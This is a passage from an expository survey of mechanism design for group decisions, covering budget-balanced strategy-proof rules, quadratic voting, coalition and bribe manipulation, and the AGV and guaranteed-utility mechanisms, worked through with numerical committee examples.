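| Member 3 | Status quo | Member 1 pays 2 to member 3 | (−2, 0, 2) |

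Nath and Sandholm prove that a strategy-proof rule with a balanced budget must have at least one sink if it involves no chance and treats all alternatives alike. Their proof requires that such a rule maximise a weighted sum of the members' values, which is guaranteed only with three or more alternatives. With two, majority voting without payments meets all the conditions and ignores nobody. But it can lose far more value than a rule with a sink, because 51 people who barely care can outvote 49 who have a lot to lose.

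If every value lies within a range of width M, ignoring one member costs the group at most M, because no one can prefer one alternative to another by more than that. The loss per member is at most M/n, and Nath and Sandholm show that no rule covered by their theorem can guarantee less. They also consider rules that accept both some inefficiency and some imbalance. When values are unrestricted, the combined loss per member, as a share of M, still cannot shrink faster than 1/n. So in large groups, mixing the two kinds of loss has no great advantage over using a sink.

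Choosing the sink at random helps in some cases. In the committee, two of the three possible sinks lead to the wrong decision, so the expected loss is 2/3, compared with a loss of 1 if the sink is fixed and is one of those two. With two alternatives, a random sink roughly halves the worst expected loss. With more alternatives than members, no strategy-proof way of choosing one sink at random improves the worst case.

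Other random rules might do better. With two members and two alternatives, a fixed sink can lose M and a random sink can lose M/2. Nath and Sandholm used a computer to search for the best possible rule on a grid of values. Even this rule must sometimes lose more than 0.2M, but their results suggest that it could lose much less than M/2.

They also tested random sinks on people's ratings of films and jokes. The average loss was about one-fifth of the worst-case limit for groups of 10, and just over one-hundredth of it for groups of 210. Ratings are only a rough substitute for values in money, but the test suggests that ignoring one person out of many rarely changes the decision.

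### Giving the surplus back

The group can also keep the efficient decision and return as much of the surplus as possible. *Redistribution in Public Project Problems via Neural Networks* (2022) credits this idea to Ruggiero Cavallo. A member's refund does not affect their incentive to report honestly if it depends only on the other members' reports, because it is then a different choice of hᵢ.

Cavallo's rule gives each member 1/n of the smallest surplus that could have arisen given the others' reports. It returns almost all of the surplus in large auctions of a single item, but it returns nothing in the three-member committee, because for any two members' reports, the third could have reported a value that made the surplus zero.

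In *Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision*, Guo (2026) studies a project that costs 1 and is worth between 0 and 1 to each of n members. If the group does not build it, each member keeps 1/n. The rule must be efficient and strategy-proof and must never run a deficit. Its *efficiency ratio* is the share of the greatest possible total value that the members are sure to keep, whatever the project is worth to them.

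In 2012 Victor Naroditskiy and colleagues found the best rule for three members, which has a ratio of 2/3. They conjectured that the best ratio approaches 1 as the group grows. In *Worst-Case VCG Redistribution Mechanism Design Based on the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2023), Guo found the best rules for up to five members by training neural networks and checking their worst cases exactly. But for large groups the best guarantee was only about 1/2, unless one assumed all values were fractions with limited denominators.

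In October 2026 Guo proved that the ratio can approach 1 without that assumption. Let s be the total of the reports, and let g be the *shortfall*, the amount by which s falls short of the cost, or 0 if it does not. The budget would balance exactly if every member had

−hᵢ = (the sum of the others' reports) + (n − 1)g/n.

This is not allowed, because g depends on member i's own report. The rule therefore has to estimate g for each member from the others' reports:

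1. It replaces the missing report with each of the other reports in turn and averages the resulting shortfalls. If everyone reports the same amount, this estimate is exact.
2. Otherwise there is an error, but the error is itself a known function of the unknown total. The rule estimates it in the same way and corrects the first estimate.
3. It then estimates the error that remains, and so on for m rounds.
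4. Finally, it adds a small charge, again based only on the others' reports, which is large enough to prevent a deficit.

If the rule could draw on all n reports, the average error after m rounds would be at most 1/Hₘ times the average report, where Hₘ is again the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. Leaving out each member's own report adds a further error of at most 4m2ᵐ/n times the average report. The efficiency ratio is therefore at least

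1 − 2(1/Hₘ + 4m2ᵐ/n).

More rounds reduce the first error but increase the second, so the number of rounds can grow only slowly with the size of the group. The guarantee approaches 1, but extremely slowly. Even with the best choice of m, the formula is positive only for groups of more than about 10,000, and it exceeds the older guarantee of 1/2 only for groups of more than 100 trillion. The rule may perform much better than this lower bound, but the proof establishes only the limit and is of little use to a real committee. The best rules for specific groups of more than five members are still unknown.

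Guo posed the problem and directed the final proof, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the method of repeated corrections and the first proof that it works.

### Quadratic voting

Another approach, *quadratic voting*, gives up exact truthfulness and efficiency in return for a simple rule with a balanced budget. Members buy votes for or against a reform, paying v² for v votes, and the reform passes if the votes for it at least equal the votes against. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) describes the version that balances the budget by dividing each member's payment equally among the others. A member's refund depends only on what the others spend, so it does not affect how many votes that member wants to buy.

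Suppose a member thinks one more vote would change the result with probability p. That vote is worth p × uᵢ to the member. The marginal cost of a vote is 2v when the member has v votes, so the member does best to buy v = p × uᵢ/2 votes. If everyone has the same p, votes are proportional to values and the efficient alternative wins.

Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Quadratic Voting*, prove that only a quadratic price has this property for all values and all p. If the price rises more slowly, members with strong preferences get too much power. For example, if v votes cost v to the power of 1.5, members buy votes in proportion to the squares of their values. The committee's votes are then proportional to −9, 4 and 4, and the reform fails. If the price rises very steeply, everyone buys about the same number of votes, as in ordinary majority voting.

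Quadratic voting doesn't compensate the losers. Suppose the committee members buy votes equal to half their values, so that the votes are −1.5, 1 and 1. The reform passes, and the members pay 2.25, 1 and 1. After refunds, member 1, who already loses from the reform, has paid a net 1.25, which members 2 and 3 share. The utilities are (−4.25, 2.625, 2.625). Members 1 and 2 could block this outcome, because their utilities sum to −1.625 and they could get 0 from the status quo.

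The simple argument for efficiency is only approximate because members do not all have the same chance of changing the result. Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, analyse the case where each member knows only his or her own value and the distribution from which all values are drawn independently. To make the analysis manageable, they assume that a very close vote leads to a result between the two alternatives. They prove that the expected inefficiency falls to zero as the group grows.

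If the average member favours the reform, the main risk comes from a single "extremist" who opposes it strongly enough to buy about as many votes as everyone else combined. Some risk has to remain, because if nobody feared an extremist, members would see almost no chance of affecting the result and would buy very few votes. One person could then overturn the decision cheaply. In a group of N members, the probability that an extremist exists is roughly proportional to 1/N.

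The result is less reassuring when members are unsure how popular the reform is. Weyl (2015), in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, points out that opponents of a popular reform may then take their own dislike of it as a sign that the vote will be close. They buy more votes per unit of value than supporters do, and some inefficiency remains even in large groups. This inefficiency never exceeded 5% in Weyl's examples. It was 4% in an example based on California's 2008 referendum on same-sex marriage, compared with 47% for majority voting.

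Collusion is a more serious weakness. Colluding voters take into account the benefit to each other, which someone voting alone ignores. Weyl shows that M colluders buy M times as many votes for each unit of value. Suppose four members value a reform at 2 each and two value it at −3 each. If they vote separately, the votes for and against are in a ratio of 8 to 6 and the reform passes. If the two opponents collude and p stays the same, their votes double, the ratio becomes 8 to 12, and the reform fails.

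Colluders can also save money without changing the result. Georgescu and colleagues describe how members on opposite sides can cancel each other's votes. In the committee, members 1 and 2 could replace their votes of −1.5 and 1 with −0.5 and 0. The total stays the same, but they pay 3 less between them. They also lose 1.5 in refunds, so they gain a net 1.5 at member 3's expense.

The number of colluders needed to do serious damage depends on what everyone else expects. For the population of California, Weyl estimates that it takes 3–7 people if nobody suspects collusion and about a thousand if the public expects it. If the colluders must also have no reason to cheat one another, they need almost a hundred people. These estimates rest on approximations, not full proofs. Small committees are much more vulnerable to collusion, because each member has a large effect on the result. Georgescu and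 colleagues recommend secret ballots, so that colluders cannot prove to one another how they voted.

A secret ballot would not prevent promises that depend only on the outcome, but these are less of a threat here than under majority rule. If member 1 promises member 2 a payment of 2.5 if the reform fails, then compared with the status quo, the reform is worth −0.5, −0.5 and 2 to the three members. These values still add up to 1, so the reform passes as long as votes are proportional to values.

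## Which rules survive when groups coordinate their reports?

Under the pivotal mechanism, no member of the committee can gain by lying alone, but members 2 and 3 can gain by lying together. If they report honestly, both are pivotal and pay 1 each. If each reports 4 instead of 2, the reform would pass even if one of their reports were left out, because the other's 4 outweighs member 1's −3. Neither is then pivotal, so neither pays. The reform passes as before, and members 2 and 3 each have a net gain of 2 instead of 1.

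They can do this without side payments or a contract. Once member 3 reports 4, member 2 pays nothing whether reporting 2 or 4, and so gains nothing by going back on the plan.

This lie does no harm to member 1, who loses 3 either way, but similar lies can lead the group to adopt an inefficient project. *On Coalition Incentive Compatibility* (Green and Laffont, 1979) gives an example in which three members value a project at (−3, 1, 1), so it is inefficient. If members 2 and 3 each report 3, the project goes ahead and neither of them pays. They gain 1 each, and member 1 loses 3. The lie is risky because they may misjudge member 1's report. If member 1 reported −5, the project would still go ahead, but members 2 and 3 would each pay 2 for something worth 1 to them.

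The best size for the lie depends on this risk. Suppose that members 2 and 3 of the committee, who value the reform at 2 each, do not know how strongly member 1 opposes it. They both report w, and the size of the opposition is z. If z is at most w, the reform passes and they pay nothing. If z is between w and 2w, it passes and each pays z − w. If z is higher, the reform fails. When every level of opposition in this range is equally likely, their expected joint gain is proportional to

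8w − w²,

which is greatest at w = 4, their joint value. Green and Laffont prove that this is approximately right for any fixed coalition in a large population: each member should report the whole coalition's total value.

### No efficient rule resists coalitions

The pivotal mechanism is one of the Groves mechanisms, which pay each member the others' reported value plus an amount the member cannot influence. Bennett and Conn (1977), in *The group incentive properties of mechanisms for the provision of public goods*, and Green and Laffont independently proved that coalitions can gain by misreporting under all the other Groves mechanisms too. If members may have any values, no rule that always chooses the efficient alternative makes honest reporting best for every coalition. A coalition gains here if its total utility rises, so the result allows side payments.

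The proof for a pair is short. Suppose that some efficient rule gave neither single members nor pairs a reason to lie. Each member's payment must then be a Groves payment. A pair acting as one has the same incentives as a single member, so the pair's joint payment must be a Groves payment too. Let member 1 report 0, and let members 2 and 3 report u₂ and u₃. The joint payment must then be the same amount K whether the reform passes or fails. Adding up the two individual payments gives u₂ + u₃ + h₂ + h₃ if it passes and h₂ + h₃ if it fails. Both cases fit one formula:

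h₂ + h₃ = K − max(0, u₂ + u₃).

But h₂ cannot depend on u₂, and h₃ cannot depend on u₃. Take the four cases in which each of the two members reports either 2 or −3, and give a case a minus sign if exactly one of them reports −3. The signed sum of the left-hand side is zero, as in the proof that the budget cannot balance. On the right-hand side, the K terms cancel, and max(0, u₂ + u₃) is 4 when both report 2 and 0 otherwise. The signed sum of the right-hand side is therefore −4 rather than zero, so no such rule exists.

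Green and Laffont also show that, for any coalition size of two or more, every efficient and strategy-proof rule gives some coalition of exactly that size a reason to lie.

A group that knows in advance which members will collude can treat each coalition as a single member, but groups rarely know this. If the committee treated members 2 and 3 as one member with a value of 4, they would together pay 3, which is member 1's loss, and could not reduce this payment by lying.

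Large populations offer some protection against coalitions. Green and Laffont assume that a coalition's members expect everyone else's reports to add up to about zero, with a variance equal to the population size N. A particular small coalition's chance of changing the decision and its expected gain then both shrink in proportion to 1/√N. They prove that a coalition smaller than the sixth root of the population is very unlikely to gain more than a negligible amount per member. In a population of a million, this covers coalitions of fewer than ten people. They expected larger coalitions to fail for other reasons, such as free riding, the cost of enforcing the agreement, and infiltration.

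### Bribes between two members

A rule might resist coalitions if it did not have to be efficient. Schummer (2000), in *Manipulation through Bribes*, considers a simple deal in which one member pays another to misreport. He calls a rule *bribe-proof* if it is strategy-proof and no such deal can benefit both members.

The pivotal mechanism fails this test. Member 3 can pay member 2 0.5 to report 4. Member 2 still pays 1 to the mechanism, so member 2 gains the full 0.5, and member 3 no longer pays anything to the mechanism. Majority voting also fails, because member 1 can pay member 2 to vote no.

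Schummer proves that if the number of alternatives is finite and members may have any values for them, a bribe-proof rule must choose the same alternative and the same payments whatever the members report. This remains true if part of every bribe is lost, as long as some of it arrives.

With two alternatives, the reason is that a member who is almost indifferent will change their report for a tiny bribe. Suppose member i's value for the reform rises while everyone else's report stays fixed. If the decision changes at some value, a strategy-proof rule must leave i indifferent between the two outcomes there. If another member j preferred one of these outcomes, j would bribe i to report for it when i's value was just on the other side of that point. Two reports by i that lead to the same decision also bring i the same payment, so if j preferred one of them, a tiny bribe would again be enough.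 A rule that prevents such bribes must therefore make j's utility independent of i's report.

By the same argument, i's utility cannot depend on j's report. If the reform passes, i's utility rises one for one with i's value, and if it fails, i's utility does not depend on i's value. So if j's report could change the decision, it would change how i's utility responds to i's value, and therefore i's utility. Hence no member's report can affect the decision.

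Rules that respond to reports can survive if preferences are restricted enough. In one of Schummer's examples, two people in neighbouring offices each have an air conditioner. The first person's machine is noisy, and everyone knows that the noise lowers the second person's utility by exactly 1. Under the rule, each person decides whether to run their own machine, but the first must pay the second 1 for running the noisy one. Neither can then affect the other's utility, so neither has any reason to offer a bribe. *On the constancy of bribe-proof solutions* (Mizukami 2003) derives Schummer's main conclusion from weaker conditions on preferences, so such exceptions are rarer than the original theorem implied.

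Schummer's test assumes that the two members trust each other and know each other's values. Without that knowledge, the briber may be cheated. Suppose member 3 offers 0.5 to a member 2 whose value is 2, in return for a report of 4. A member 2 whose value is already 4 could claim that it is 2, accept the money and then report honestly.

This problem prevents pairs from manipulating some efficient rules. As Schummer explains, Crémer's *Manipulations by Coalitions Under Asymmetric Information* (1996) studies coalitions whose own agreements must be strategy-proof. When there are two alternatives, some Groves mechanisms cannot be manipulated by any such pair. Groups of three can manipulate every Groves mechanism, although two of the three can always manipulate the group's agreement.

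### Ten people and a costly project

Groups that coordinate their reports can do harm even without bribes. Bierbrauer and Hellwig (2015), in *Robustly Coalition-Proof Incentive Mechanisms for Public Good Provision are Voting Mechanisms*, give an example in which ten people decide whether to build a project that costs 40, or 4 each. Each person values it at 0, 3 or 10. They use the pivotal mechanism, so they split the cost equally if they build the project. Anyone whose report changes the decision pays an additional charge.

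| People with values of 10, 3 and 0 | Total value | Outcome of honest reports | Profitable lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 7 and 0 | 51 | Project; everyone pays 4 | The seven report 0; no project, and nobody pays |
| 3, 4 and 3 | 42 | Project; those with 10 pay 8, the others 4 | Everyone reports 10; project, and everyone pays 4 |
| 3, 3 and 4 | 39 | No project; those with 0 pay 3 | Everyone reports 0; no project, and nobody pays |

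In the first row the project is efficient, but the seven people who value it at 3 each lose 1 because they have to pay 4. Their honest reports are needed to show that the project is worth building, but reporting honestly leaves them worse off. If all seven report 0, the reported total falls to 30 and the project does not go ahead. It would be enough for five of them to report 0, since the total would then be 36, at which nobody has to pay.

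Free riding does not threaten this coalition. If the other six report 0, the seventh cannot make the project go ahead by reporting 3, and saves nothing by trying. Members lose nothing by reporting falsely, so Green and Laffont's expectation that large coalitions would break down does not hold here.

In the other two rows, the lie changes the payments but not the decision. Not everyone has to lie. In the second row, one person who values the project at 3 can report 10. That person still pays 4, and the three people with values of 10 are no longer pivotal, so each saves 4.

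Bennett and Conn, as well as Green and Laffont, had concentrated on lies of this kind, which are possible only when the mechanism collects more money than the project costs. Such surpluses are rare in large groups, where the lie in the first row matters more because it works when no single person is pivotal.

### Rules that work whatever members believe

Bierbrauer and Hellwig then ask which rules are immune to both kinds of lie. They consider only *anonymous* rules, which treat people with the same value alike, and require two kinds of protection.

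A rule is *robustly incentive-compatible* if honesty is best for each member when the others are honest, whatever the members believe about one another's values. A member might be certain that the others have any particular set of values, so honesty has to be best for every set they could have. For members who know their own values, this is the same as strategy-proofness.

The condition excludes payments designed around what members are known to believe. Safronov's *Coalition-proof full efficient implementation* uses such payments to modify the classic mechanisms so that, under certain conditions, neither individuals nor groups gain by misreporting.

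A rule is *robustly coalition-proof* if, again whatever the members believe, no coalition has a plan of false reports that meets three conditions:

- Everyone who lies expects to do at least as well as under honest reporting, and someone expects to do better.
- Each member's report is a best response to everyone else's.
- No smaller group within the coalition can profitably depart from the plan, unless a still smaller group would undo that departure in turn.

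The last condition comes from *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, in which Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987) argued that people who can talk freely but cannot make binding commitments will keep only self-enforcing agreements. Bierbrauer and Hellwig also rule out side payments within coalitions. All these restrictions make it harder for a coalition to succeed, so many rules might survive.

### Why everyone must pay the same

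The first consequence is that payments can depend only on whether the project goes ahead. Suppose the project does not go ahead for some list of reports, and member i's report is then changed to 0. Under a strategy-proof rule, the lower report cannot make the project go ahead. Since the decision is the same, i's payment must be the same too.

Now consider another member j, and suppose i's change of report altered j's payment. When i's true value is the one that makes j pay more, i could give the other report instead. This would make no difference to i and leave j better off, so i and j would form a successful coalition. Under a coalition-proof rule, j's payment must therefore be the same for both of i's reports.

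Changing the reports to 0 one at a time in this way produces a list of zeros without altering anyone's payment. The reports are then all equal, so by anonymity everyone pays the same amount, P⁰. If the project goes ahead, raising the reports one at a time to the highest possible value shows in the same way that everyone pays the same amount, P¹.

This part of the argument needs only coalitions of two. It rules out the pivotal mechanism's extra charges, so agents can no longer reduce payments without changing the decision.

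### Why only the number of votes can count

A member gains from the project if its value to that member is more than P¹ − P⁰, the extra amount he or she must pay for it. Members who gain are supporters and the others are opponents, assuming that nobody is exactly indifferent. Bierbrauer and Hellwig's main theorem is that a rule with the equal payments just described is robustly incentive-compatible and robustly coalition-proof if and only if the decision depends only on the number of supporters, and more supporters never prevent the project. Such a rule is equivalent to a vote in which the project goes ahead if enough members are in favour.

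To see why only the number of supporters can affect the decision, suppose that two lists of values have the same number of supporters, but the rule builds the project for list A and not for list B. Because the rule is anonymous, we can rearrange the lists so that the same people are supporters in both. Let C be a third list that combines the supporters' values in A with the opponents' values in B.

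Suppose the rule rejects the project for C. When the true values are those in A, the opponents can stop the project by reporting their values from B, which turns the list into C. If the rule instead accepts the project for C, the supporters can get it approved when the true values are those in B by reporting their values from A. One of the two coalitions must therefore succeed. Its members all want the same decision, so no smaller group within it has a reason to back out. Any member whose honest report would reverse the decision would be worse off for giving it.

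In the ten-person example, let A be the list with seven values of 3 and B the same list with those values replaced by 0. An efficient rule builds the project for A but not for B, and the seven opponents can turn A into B by reporting 0 instead of 3.

Conversely, groups cannot manipulate a rule that only counts votes, because supporters who lie can only reduce the number of yes votes and opponents who lie can only increase it. Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that majority voting resists group manipulation, and the theorem extends this to every threshold.

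Coalitions that include both supporters and opponents are harder to rule out when members are uncertain about one another. A supporter might agree to vote no in some circumstances in exchange for an opponent voting yes in others, if each believes the circumstances they prefer are more likely. But the opponents would do better to vote no every time, because they would still get the rejections they had bargained for and would also prevent the approvals they had agreed to accept. The plan is therefore not self-enforcing and fails the third condition. This half of the proof does not cover some extreme beliefs, where a member's own situation leads them to rule out events they would have thought possible in another situation.

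The theorem extends to projects of several sizes when each additional unit costs the same and payments exactly cover the cost. If each additional unit costs more than the last, the group can vote on each one separately. It might build the first unit if enough people prefer one unit to none, and the second if enough people prefer two units to one. These votes provide more information than a single vote, but each result still depends only on how many people are in favor.

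### The efficient decision is sometimes missed

Economists often criticise voting because it does not take into account how strongly people feel. According to the theorem, any rule that meets Bierbrauer and Hellwig's requirements has the same defect. Such a rule cannot always be efficient if the project is worth its cost under one list of values but not under another that has at least as many supporters.

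The committee's reform is a case of this kind. Its values match those of a project that costs each of the three members 3 and is worth 0, 5 and 5 to them. If the two supporters valued the project at 4 each, its total value would be 8 and its total cost 9, so the committee should reject it. But the vote would still be two to one in favour, so a rule that accepts the project in the first case must also accept it in the second.

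In the ten-person example with equal cost shares, only the people who value the project at 10 support it. Suppose there are three of them. The project is efficient if at least four of the other seven value it at 3, but the vote is three to seven regardless. If three votes are enough to approve it, the group can lose up to 10 by building a project worth 30 at a cost of 40. If three votes are too few, the group can lose up to 11 by rejecting a project worth 51.

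The best threshold depends on how much the designer of the rule expects each side to value the project. If each opponent is equally likely to value it at 0 or 3, three yes votes imply an expected total of 30 + 7 × 1.5 = 40.5, just above the cost, while two imply only 32. Three votes out of ten should be enough in this case, because supporters care much more than opponents. Bierbrauer and Hellwig see majority rule as a natural choice when the designer has no information about which side feels more strongly.

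A group can also change who supports the project by charging people when it does not go ahead. Bierbrauer and Hellwig consider a charge of 1.1 a head. Building the project then costs each person only an additional 2.9, so people who value it at 3 become supporters. If exactly three people value it at 10, a threshold of seven votes always gives the efficient decision. This works only if that number is known, since seven supporters who each value the project at 3 would have a total value of only 21.

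The charge also wastes 11 whenever the group rejects the project. In this example, that is worse than always building it, which would lose at most 10. A charge of 1 a head or less would not solve the problem, because it would not change anyone's vote.

Some theorists think the robustness requirement is too strict. Börgers and Smith accept that a designer who does not know people's beliefs cannot build them into the rule. But people's choices under a fixed rule may still depend on their beliefs, and they give examples in which allowing this dependence makes everyone better off. Bierbrauer and Hellwig leave open whether their theorem holds under this weaker requirement.

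### Adding side payments

Bierbrauer and Hellwig's theorem assumes that coalitions cannot use side payments. Allowing side payments would give coalitions more ways to succeed, so every rule the theorem excludes would remain excluded. Only voting rules could still qualify, and they might fail too.

Majority voting on the committee's reform, for example, is coalition-proof without side payments but not once member 1 can buy member 2's vote.

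Such deals can also correct a bad decision. Suppose the ten people need four yes votes but have only three, and the other seven each value the project at 3. One supporter can pay one of the seven 1.5 to vote yes. The supporter gains 6 − 1.5 = 4.5, the recipient gains 0.5, and the group gets a project worth 11 more than it costs.

Some votes are safe even with side payments. In the five-member committee under majority rule, for example, the single opponent could not afford the two votes needed to defeat the reform. But a coalition-proof rule has to be safe for every possible list of values. By Schummer's theorem, if those values are unrestricted, no voting rule whose result depends on the votes is coalition-proof. The claim that voting resists groups therefore assumes that members cannot or will not pay one another.

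Bierbrauer and Hellwig conjecture that side payments matter less as the group grows. A small coalition is unlikely to change the decision, and a large one has to persuade its members to contribute. A member loses nothing by misreporting when no single report matters, but does lose any money he or she contributes. Each member would see that his or her own contribution made almost no difference, and would prefer to leave the payments to others. The conjecture is plausible if no one has a very large stake, but less convincing if one member stands to lose so much that he or she would pay for many votes alone.

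### When no single report matters

A companion paper, *Public-Good Provision in Large Economies* (Bierbrauer and Hellwig, 2015), models the population as a continuum, in which each person is too small to affect the decision. Honesty, efficiency and a balanced budget then no longer conflict. The group can ask everyone how much they value the project, build it if the average value exceeds the cost per person, and divide the cost equally. Nobody gains by lying, because one person's report changes neither the decision nor what they pay.

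Groups can still change the decision. Suppose the project costs 4 a head, 30% of people value it at 10, a share *a* value it at 3, and the rest value it at 0. The average value is 3 + 3*a*, so the project is efficient if *a* is more than one third. But everyone who values it at 0 or 3 would rather not pay 4. Together they can always stop it by having enough of them report 0 that fewer than a third of the population report 3.

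The companion paper also answers an objection to the first theorem. The proof that a rule which measures intensity will fail relies on cases in which a coalition knows everyone's values, including outsiders', but real coalitions seldom know that much. In the continuum, Bierbrauer and Hellwig therefore count only *robustly blocking* coalitions. Such a coalition's plan may depend on its members' values, but not on outsiders' values or anyone's beliefs. The plan must also benefit the members whatever they believe, provided they think it might change the outcome.

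Fewer coalitions can meet this standard, but the conclusion is the same for any *monotonic* rule, meaning that higher reported values never stop a project that would otherwise go ahead. Under such a rule, supporters never lose by reporting the highest possible value, and opponents never lose by reporting the lowest. If everyone exaggerated this much, the decision would depend only on the size of each side. If honest reports led to a different decision, the side that preferred the exaggerated result could get it by exaggerating, whatever the other side did. A rule that no coalition can robustly block must therefore decide as if everyone had exaggerated, so its decision can depend only on the number of supporters.

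Conversely, no coalition can robustly block a voting rule. A coalition of only supporters or only opponents cannot gain by lying, as before. A coalition that includes both would have to make the project happen in some situations and stop it in others, and this cannot benefit both sides under all beliefs.

The result depends on leaving out people who are exactly indifferent. Either side could recruit them without paying them, so if they could make up a noticeable share of the population, the only rules to survive would be to always build the project or to never build it.

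Bierbrauer and Hellwig prove that side payments do not help coalitions in this setting. If a coalition paid more to members with some values than to those with others, everyone would claim to have the best-paid value, so all members must receive the same amount. This amount cannot be negative, because people could avoid paying by refusing to join, and their refusal would not affect the decision. It can be positive only if the organiser funds it with his or her own money.

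The proof requires the payments to work whatever people believe. If a coalition could adapt the payments to its members' beliefs, members who disagreed about the likely outcome could bet against one another. They might then care more about their expected winnings than about the project, and perhaps no rule would be coalition-proof.

The argument also holds only for a population in which no single person's participation affects the outcome. The committee of three is at the other extreme, because member 2's vote alone can decide whether the reform passes.

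## Can payments based on expected effects resist colluding groups?

Bierbrauer and Hellwig showed that a rule that must resist colluding groups, whatever members believe, can do little more than count votes. A collective has more options if it knows how likely each member is to have each value. It can require only that honesty be each member's best choice on average when the others are honest, which makes truth-telling a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*.

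### Paying for expected effects

In 1979 Kenneth Arrow, and separately Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, published an efficient rule of this kind that balances its budget. Economists call it the *AGV mechanism*.

Let Gᵢ be the change that member i's report makes to the total value the others can expect from the decision. The mechanism chooses the efficient alternative, pays Gᵢ to member i and collects the money from the others in equal shares. Member i therefore receives

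tᵢ = Gᵢ − (the sum of the others' G)/(n − 1).

The payments sum to zero because the others pay exactly what each member receives. Member i's report affects only the first term, so member i weighs the others' expected value along with his or her own. An honest report maximizes the expected total, so it is member i's best choice.

Unlike a Groves payment, Gᵢ depends only on member i's own report and the known probabilities, so the other members can fund it without changing their own incentives.

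*From the Social Choice Problem to a Collusion-Proof Tendering Mechanism* (Csóka, 2026) gives an example with three members. Each values a reform at −6 or 10 with equal probability, independently of the others. The reform is efficient if at least two members value it at 10. The efficient decision is worth 9 to the group on average, or 3 to each member.

If member 1 reports −6, the reform passes only if both others report 10, which happens a quarter of the time. The others' expected total value is then 20/4 = 5. It was 6 before the report, so G₁ = −1. If member 1 reports 10, the reform fails only if both others report −6. Their expected total value is then (4 + 4 + 20)/4 = 7, so G₁ = 1.

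### How two members can profit

Now suppose that members 1 and 2 have values of −6 and 10, and that they both report 10.

| Member 3's value | Reports of members 1 and 2 | Decision | Payments to members 1, 2 and 3 | Joint utility of members 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | −6 and 10 | Status quo | −1, 2, −1 | 1 |
| −6 | 10 and 10 | Reform | 1, 1, −2 | 6 |
| 10 | −6 and 10 | Reform | −2, 1, 1 | 3 |
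| 10 | 10 and 10 | Reform | 0, 0, 0 | 4 |

The lie raises the joint utility of members 1 and 2 whatever member 3's value is. On average, member 1 loses 1 and member 2 gains 4, so member 2 could pay 2 to member 1 to take part. Csóka mentions another example in which both colluders gain without any side payment.

The lie changes the decision, which leaves member 3 worse off by an average of 3, and the mechanism also makes member 3 pay 1 more. The mechanism calculates the effect of member 1's report as if member 2's value were still unknown, and it splits the bill equally regardless of who gained or lost. Safronov also criticizes the equal shares because a member has to help pay for a report even when it does not affect that member.

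Honesty can be a doubtful prediction under AGV even when nobody colludes. In another of Csóka's examples, a group can make a small investment, a large one or none. Members 1 and 2 each have a low or a high type with equal probability:

| Investment | Member 1, low or high | Member 2, low or high | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 or 20 | 0 | −10 |
| Large | 20 or 32 | 5 or 10 | −30 |

The rule makes no investment if member 1 reports low, a small one if only member 1 reports high, and a large one if both report high. This choice is always efficient, although in some cases another choice is equally efficient. Member 1 pays 15 more for reporting high instead of low, and member 2 pays 4 more.

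A high member 1 gains at least 20 − 15 = 5 by reporting high, so member 1 reports high at least half the time. A high member 2 can then expect to gain at least 5 − 4 = 1 by reporting high. Given this, a low member 1 never loses on average by reporting high, and may gain. Once member 1 always reports high, a low member 2 gains 5 − 4 = 1 by also reporting high. The group ends up always making the large investment, even when both members are low and the investment is worth 20 + 5 − 30 = −5. Csóka proves that honesty survives this kind of reasoning if there are never any ties, but near-ties can leave honesty barely better than lying.

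### Settling with each person affected

Safronov proposed that each pair of members settle directly with each other. In *A collusion-proof dynamic mechanism*, Csóka, Liu and colleagues study a rule for decisions made over time, as members keep learning new information. Its single-decision version works like Safronov's. Csóka calls it the *guaranteed-utility mechanism*, or TU-GUM, where TU stands for transferable utility.

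Everyone reports at the same time, and the group then processes the reports in an order fixed in advance. After processing each report, the group recalculates what every other member can expect from the final decision. A member whose prospects have improved pays the reporter the amount of the improvement. If a member's prospects have worsened, the reporter compensates that member for the loss.

Suppose that members 1, 2 and 3 report −6, −6 and 10:

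1. At first, each member can expect 3. Member 1's report lowers this to 2.5 for each of the others, so member 1 pays them 0.5 each.
2. Member 2's report ensures that the reform will fail. Member 1's expected value rises from −1.5 to 0, so member 1 pays 1.5 to member 2. Member 3's falls from 2.5 to 0, so member 2 pays 2.5 to member 3.
3. Member 3's report cannot change the decision, so nobody pays anything.

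The net payments are −2.5, −0.5 and 3. They sum to zero because every payment goes from one member to another. A different order would change them, but Safronov shows that it would not change what an honest member with a given value can expect when the others are honest. The group can average the payments over all orders to treat everyone alike. Each reporter then receives the Shapley value of the effects of his or her report.

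With these averaged payments, an honest member can count on an average of 3, whatever the other two report:

| The others' reports | Utility if the member's value is −6 | Utility if it is 10 | Average | Average under AGV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | −6 + 2 = −4 | 10 + 0 = 10 | 3 | 1 |
| −6 and 10 | 0 − 3 = −3 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 3 | 5 |
| −6 and −6 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 6 = 6 | 3 | 1 |

Under AGV, the others could limit an honest member to an average of 1, but under TU-GUM they cannot affect that member's average. When another member's report changes what the honest member can expect from the decision, an equal payment in the opposite direction cancels the change. The honest member's own report also changes everyone's prospects, including their own, but the good and bad surprises average out to zero.

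### Guarantees that use up the total

Suppose members 1 and 2 collude and member 3 is honest. Member 3 still gets an average of 3. The payments balance, so the three members' utilities cannot add up to more than 9 on average. Members 1 and 2 can therefore get at most 6 together on average, which is what they get by being honest. Side payments between them only divide this total, so they cannot make both members better off.

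The coalition cannot gain even if its members first tell each other their values. Members 1 and 2, with values of −6 and 10, expect a joint utility of 4 if they report honestly and 3 if they both report 10. The difference of 1 is the average loss to the whole group from passing the reform when it should fail. Safronov proves in general that a coalition bears the full loss from any inefficiency it causes, so the mechanism is coalition-proof with side payments.

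*Guaranteed Payoff Equilibrium* defines a *guaranteed utility equilibrium* as a set of strategies in which every player secures some utility whatever the others do, and these guarantees add up to the greatest achievable total. One exists in every finite two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (2026) uses a version that does not add up utilities. It requires that each player, acting alone, can secure the utility the outcome gives them, and that no other non-random outcome helps someone without hurting someone else.

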